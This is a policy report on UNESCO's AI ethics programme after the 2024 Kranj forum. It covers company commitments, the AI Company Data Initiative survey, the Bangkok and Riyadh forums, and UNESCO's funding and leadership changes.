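LG AI Research assessed about 60 projects in 2025 and found 219 potential risks, according to its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026). Sixty per cent of these concerned problems with data, such as unrepresentative samples or unclear copyright. Teams had carried out 82% of the remedies by the end of their projects, compared with 81% the year before. LG attributes the rest mainly to postponed projects and remedies carried over to later phases.

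The laboratory also investigated copyright, one of the risks in the Kranj letter. It built an AI agent that traces datasets back to their original sources, and ran it on 2,852 open datasets whose licences appeared to permit commercial use. Only 605 could be used to train commercial AI.

All these figures come from LG itself, and an outsider cannot tell whether the teams missed serious risks or whether the remedies worked. According to the report, external specialists did test LG's models by trying to make them produce harmful answers. One product, a home hub by LG Electronics, also had a partly external check and received an ethics certificate from IEEE, an engineering association. LG AI Research assessed its sister company's product, and IEEE's standards body then reviewed it independently, according to IEEE SA's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities*.

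LG has clearly collaborated with UNESCO too. In 2026 they launched a free online course on AI ethics, with ten modules taught by academics from institutions including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Alan Turing Institute. LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO Globally Launch the Global MOOC on Ethics of AI* describes the course as the first major outcome of their partnership.

Telefónica has had AI principles since 2018, six years before it signed the letter. Telefónica says that, under its governance model, it identifies the AI systems it uses, assesses their risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment, chooses measures to reduce those risks, and verifies that each system meets the requirements before deployment. It also trains a "champion" for responsible AI in each business unit and gives all employees a guide to generative AI. The model corresponds closely to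 the letter's passages on due diligence and ex-ante testing. But Telefónica's description contains no figures like LG's, so readers can't tell how many systems the company has assessed or whether it has ever stopped one.

Microsoft's practices also match much of the letter. In *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its answers to a voluntary OECD questionnaire, Microsoft lists impact assessments, customer feedback, incident response and "red teaming", in which testers imitate hostile users. It uses these to decide whether to deploy a system, and says it must also be able to respond to new risks after deployment. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that the company extended its tools for measuring and reducing risks to cover images, audio and video as well as text. Unlike the Kranj letter, the OECD's questionnaire at least requires participants to answer the same specific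 questions.

There is less evidence for the other five. GSMA, with Telefónica's help, developed a roadmap that telephone operators can use to judge how mature their responsible AI practices are, according to Telefónica's *Learn more about the tools key to guaranteeing responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Salesforce and Lenovo joined the Business Council and sent people to Montevideo, which counts as collaboration but is not evidence of due diligence. There is no obvious public evidence of what Mastercard or INNIT have done under the letter.

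The companies have mostly kept the promise to collaborate, and LG, Telefónica and Microsoft have published evidence of the testing that the letter calls for. This doesn't show that the letter changed much, because Telefónica's principles and LG's first report came before it, and companies with such programmes were the ones most likely to sign. LG says its impact assessment responds to growing regulatory expectations, such as the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Telefónica also cited the EU act when it revised its principles, in *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles*.

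### The AI Company Data Initiative

UNESCO's main attempt to find out what companies do about AI is the AI Company Data Initiative (AICDI), a voluntary survey and dataset it runs with the Thomson Reuters Foundation. They launched it in October 2024 as the AI Governance Disclosure Initiative and published their first report in March 2026.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers included more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, and chose the largest firms in each sector. They aimed for about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and let investors nominate some companies.

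A language model then read each company's public documents, such as annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on AI, and filled in the survey. It was supposed to record an answer only if the document contained explicit evidence, and to put anything doubtful in a separate field. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This is a sensible way to cover thousands of firms, but an error could easily survive if nobody checked the entry and the company did not respond.

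| What companies disclosed | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Alignment of the strategy with a formal governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| No impact assessment of AI at all | 72% |

Of the 13% of companies that cited a governance framework, 53% named the EU AI Act. Of the companies that reported an impact assessment, 11% reported one on the environment and 7% one on human rights. Companies are evidently much more willing to announce a strategy than to explain how they check its effects.

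These figures cover only what companies have disclosed, which may differ from what they do. A company may assess its systems carefully without publishing anything about it, or may ignore an excellent policy it has published. The researchers therefore recorded missing evidence as "insufficient information" rather than assuming that the company lacked the practice.

The report also cannot show whether the eight signatories kept their commitments. The researchers looked for patterns across regions and sectors and did not evaluate individual companies. Telefónica appears in several case studies, but these are examples of good practice, not audits. GSMA and INNIT are unlikely to qualify for a list based on market value and number of employees. The underlying data are more promising, since participating companies receive their own scorecards and investors can compare firms. UNESCO could ask the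 signatories to publish their scorecards, which would take little effort but might embarrass them.

### Do voluntary commitments work?

One argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can change their practices while parliaments are still debating laws. In Chile, that debate has already continued from one government into the next. Lidia Arthur Brito, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General, writes in her foreword to the AICDI report that industry leaders and investors cannot wait for legislation. A company that already assesses its systems will also find it easier to comply when a law takes effect.

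There is some evidence that outside pressure can work without a law. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition of investors and civil society groups that asked 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Within a year and a half, 19 had published principles for the first time. Some companies acknowledged that the coalition had caused or hastened their decision, but ChatGPT appeared during the same period, so others might have published anyway. Among 200 large technology companies that the Alliance tracks, the number with AI principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 71 in 2024. The number with formal bodies to govern AI rose from 19 to 41 in one year.

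The same research also provides much of the evidence against voluntary schemes. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that companies rarely explain how they apply their principles, and that assessments of AI's effects on human rights remain badly underdeveloped. The share of AI principles that explicitly cover human rights fell from 60% to 53%, although the number must have risen, because many more companies had principles. Worst of all, the largest American cloud companies mostly avoided talking to the investors. Voluntary schemes, including the one signed at Kranj, reach only companies willing to take part, which may not be the ones whose products pose the greatest risks.

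Companies have also broken promises before. On the day the forum opened, Mama Fatima Singhateh, the UN's expert on the sexual exploitation of children, said that big technology companies had been "less reliable" than they had promised in detecting child abuse online, UN News reported. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation have acknowledged that without mandatory standards and clear legal accountability, corporate practice can be inconsistent and opaque and can favour speed over responsibility.

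The case against voluntary commitments is stronger for a letter like the one from Kranj than it is in general. The investors had a list of companies, a specific request, and researchers who checked whether each company had met it. They also owned shares, and companies tend to answer letters from shareholders. UNESCO had a broad statement of principles and no plan to check whether the companies followed it. It could fix part of this without any new law by asking each signatory to publish, as LG already does, how many systems it assessed, what risks it found and how many it dealt with. Outsiders would still have to take the numbers largely on trust, but they could see which companies published none.

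## What did UNESCO do after Kranj?

UNESCO could not force governments or companies to keep their promises, so after Kranj it offered them information, advice and more meetings. It has done this with an increasingly uncertain budget.

### The Observatory

The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory is a website meant to help governments learn from each other. Gabriela Ramos presented it at Kranj with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, and Reinhard Scholl of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They planned to collect readiness reports, good practice and research there, and to connect people who work on AI governance.

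It is unclear how much of the site existed at the time. GOV.SI wrote that UNESCO and its partners were still setting it up, while lifelong-learning.lu's *UNESCO launches Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory* (2024), published a week after the forum, treats Kranj as the launch. These accounts can both be right, since a website may open long before most of its content is added. The early version had country profiles, a "Lab" for experts' research and policy recommendations, and global statistics on AI incidents, national strategies, private investment and patents. Most of the readiness reports came later. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue of UN projects, lists them as something the Observatory "will host".

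The partners added new tools and resources in the autumn of 2024, according to *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* (Werner, 2024). By then, the partners included the McGovern Foundation, one of the RAM's donors.

Even a complete collection of readiness reports would go out of date quickly. Someone who read only Chile's 2023 report would miss the new AI policy and the long dispute over the AI bill. Statistics on AI investment and incidents age even faster. The Observatory is therefore a reasonable place to start learning about a country, but it isn't enough on its own.

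### The expert networks

AI Ethics Experts without Borders is a network of academics, consultants, officials and people from companies who advise governments on request. They mainly use the RAM and the EIA, and also contribute to UNESCO's research. ITU dates the network's launch to the Kranj forum and lists Harvard, MIT, the University of Ghana and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the network's academic partners. The network's government partners are the more than 70 states in the Group of Friends of the Recommendation, an informal alliance open to any member state.

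UNESCO also launched this network well before it was finished. In its 2025 submission to the UN, UNESCO wrote that a project with European Commission money was "establishing" the network. The experts may have advised many ministries since the launch, but neither UNESCO's submission nor ITU's catalogue names a country they helped or a document they wrote. The idea is good, because officials drafting Cambodia's data protection law, for example, could use advice from someone who has already drafted one elsewhere.

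The women's network, Women4Ethical AI, existed before the Kranj forum, where it issued its statement on gender-inclusive AI. UNESCO has since planned an outlook study on AI and gender, also with McGovern money. Good figures would probably help the network's cause more than another statement. The readiness assessments have already provided some. In Senegal, for example, women make up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

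UNESCO also has national commissions, which connect it with each country's ministries and institutions. On 9 February 2024, three days after the forum ended, the German, Korean and Slovenian commissions held an online seminar where more than 80 representatives compared how their countries were applying the Recommendation, according to iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

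### Bangkok, June 2025

The third Global Forum, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, was the first outside Europe. It drew at least twice as many people as Kranj, but the counts differ. UNESCO first counted over 1,200 participants from 88 countries, while IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) gives more than 2,700 from 90 countries. The later figure may include people who followed online or attended side events, since the number of participants more than doubled while the number of countries hardly changed.

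The forum again gave governments a chance to show their progress, but UNESCO also added a useful exercise in which participants reviewed one another's readiness assessments. UNESCO describes this as "global peer review". Officials from another country can probably be blunter than a consultant who depends on the ministry.

The other addition was a research workshop. UNESCO and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana that works under UNESCO's auspices, chose the papers through a worldwide call. One track covered the technical side of AI governance, and the other covered social science, law, policy and philosophy. The proceedings appeared in January 2026 and contain 36 abstracts, on subjects including health, cultural diversity, the environment and ethical impact assessment. Twelve of the papers won a prize or an honourable mention. Abstracts are a modest result for a four-day conference,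 but readers can check and criticise them.

### Riyadh, September 2026

Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth forum from 14 to 17 September 2026, with the opening ceremony on the 15th. UNESCO's partners were the Saudi Data and AI Authority and the International Centre for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh. The theme was improving global cooperation to promote the ethical governance of AI, according to 吴 and 罗's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *全球人工智能伦理论坛探讨伦理原则落地实施*. All 194 member states received invitations, and organisers expected more than 100 speakers.

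Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, told the opening ceremony that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). She said the forum would explore how to put ethical principles into practice. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, the president of the Saudi authority, also wanted to "turn shared principles into action". The Prague forum in 2022 had already been intended to put the Recommendation into practice. Some repetition is natural because the work is never finished, but by the fourth forum one would hope to hear more about which actions had worked.

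Alghamdi added that countries should share common principles while fitting their policies to their own priorities and cultures. This flexibility is sensible for many parts of the Recommendation. A country with several languages needs different datasets from a country with one, and a poor country may want to fund electricity before auditors. But flexibility is dangerous for the provisions on human rights, because a government could excuse mass surveillance by calling it a national priority.

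Unlike Kranj, the Riyadh forum produced a declaration. Participants adopted it on 15 September, at the end of a ministerial session behind closed doors, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). About 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum. They agreed to:

- keep relying on the Recommendation as a common framework;
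- increase UNESCO's support for countries that are writing national AI strategies;
- pay particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and narrow the gaps in access to AI infrastructure;
- cooperate more with companies, universities and civil society on problems that cross borders.

Most of this repeats what all member states accepted in 2021. The promise of more support is the most practical part, but it would cost money, and allAfrica reports no budget, deadline or way to check progress.

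The choice of Saudi Arabia as host deserved more discussion than it seems to have received. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says* (2026) reports that the minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, said hosting the forum reflected the kingdom's advanced international position. Alriyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia* reports that the Director-General welcomed Saudi efforts to advance ethical AI. But Saudi courts have sentenced people to long prison terms for social media posts, and human rights are the first of the Recommendation's values. UNESCO can reasonably answer that it has to work with all its members, and that a forum held only in liberal democracies would address those who already agree, but it could still have praised the kingdom less.

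| | Kranj, 2024 | Bangkok, 2025 | Riyadh, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two days | Four days | Four days |
| Reported attendance | Over 600 people from almost 70 countries | Over 1,200 people from 88 countries at first, later over 2,700 from 90 | About 60 ministers and international representatives, plus companies and experts |
| New element | Progress reports by governments | Peer review of readiness assessments; research workshop | Closed ministerial session |
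| Documents | Letter by eight companies; statement by Women4Ethical AI | 36 research abstracts | Joint declaration |

### What governments reported to UNESCO

Although the Recommendation is voluntary, governments have to report regularly to UNESCO on how they apply it. UNESCO sent them a questionnaire for the first round, and Germany returned its answers in February 2025.

Many of the questions were easy. UNESCO asked whether the government had shared the Recommendation with its ministries, whether a translation existed and whether anyone had organised events about it. Germany listed fourteen ministries and federal offices, and its list of events ran to several pages. When UNESCO asked whether the country had taken part in meetings such as the Global Forum, Germany cited the online seminar about Kranj that its own commission had helped organise.

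In its answers about UNESCO's tools, Germany said it had used neither the RAM nor the EIA and had no interest in doing so. It had instead commissioned an academic study of five policy areas at the end of 2021, before the RAM existed. Its development ministry had also used the Recommendation to build its own method for finding risks in AI projects, and had tested that method with six partner countries in Africa and Asia. So a country can take the Recommendation seriously without appearing in UNESCO's count of readiness assessments.

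One rich country with many experts is a poor guide to the other 193 members. A proper assessment would require knowing how many governments replied and whether any had changed a law or stopped a harmful system because of the Recommendation. Governments that have done little have little reason to reply, so even all the replies together would probably overstate progress.

The General Conference, which had adopted the Recommendation on AI, met in Samarkand from 30 October to 13 November 2025 and adopted another on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that interact with the brain. The *Review of the 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Delegation to UNESCO, presents this as one of the main results and does not mention the Recommendation on AI. UNESCO now has two standards on new technologies to carry out and is less sure who will pay for the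 work.

### Money, membership and leadership

When the American envoy Seth Center spoke at Kranj, the United States had been back in UNESCO for only eight months. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, and the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026) also lists the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council among the organisations affected by US withdrawals, and notes that in January 2026 the president ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies.

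UNESCO was short of money even before this. MOPAN (2025), a network of mainly donor governments that assesses international organisations, found that significant extra funds had arrived only when the United States rejoined in June 2023. UNESCO had also promised more spending than its 2022–2025 budget could cover. At the October 2025 Executive Board meeting, member states shared a sense of urgency about the finances and discussed the effect of withdrawals, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025).

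The readiness assessments are probably safer than much of UNESCO's work, because outside donors pay for so many of them. One donor, the McGovern Foundation, is American, so some American money may continue after the US government has left. But donors generally prefer to pay for projects with a clear end, such as a country report, rather than for permanent staff. UNESCO's AI programme most needs permanent staff to update a website or ask a company what it has done since signing a letter.

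UNESCO's leadership has also changed. Khaled El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, replaced Audrey Azoulay as Director-General on 15 November 2025. At the time of the Kranj forum, Ramos led the social and human sciences sector, which is responsible for AI ethics. By 2026 Lidia Brito was running both that sector and the natural sciences, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. Combining the roles might help, since AI concerns both sectors, but it also leaves Brito less time for AI ethics.

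MOPAN was positive about UNESCO overall, crediting it with rare expertise and influence over governments, but found that it needed better indicators of what its work achieves. That criticism applies to the AI programme. UNESCO regularly publishes how many countries have started an assessment and how many people attended a forum, but these figures don't measure whether governments changed anything.

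### The UN's Global Dialogue

Two newer UN initiatives overlap with UNESCO's work on AI and may compete with it. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025). Both are meant to strengthen international cooperation, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The first Dialogue took place in July 2026, two months before Riyadh.

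Regnér suggested a division of labour in her opening speech. According to 吴 and 罗, the Dialogue had stressed that every country should have a say in governing AI, and the Riyadh forum would discuss how to put that vision into practice. UNESCO has some claim to the practical role because nearly every country has accepted its detailed text, and it has spent years working with ministries on assessments.

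The Dialogue has its own advantages. The United States will still belong to the General Assembly after it leaves UNESCO, so the Dialogue can at least invite the government of the country where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based. The UN may also raise more money. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to ensure that AI benefits everyone, according to a UN news list compiled by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. If governments paid for even a small part of it, the fund could help poorer countries more than another declaration would.

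The two series of meetings can coexist if UNESCO sticks to helping individual countries. The Riyadh declaration's general appeals for cooperation were closer to what the Dialogue already does. Large governments can easily send people to both, but a small ministry with three AI officials may have to choose.
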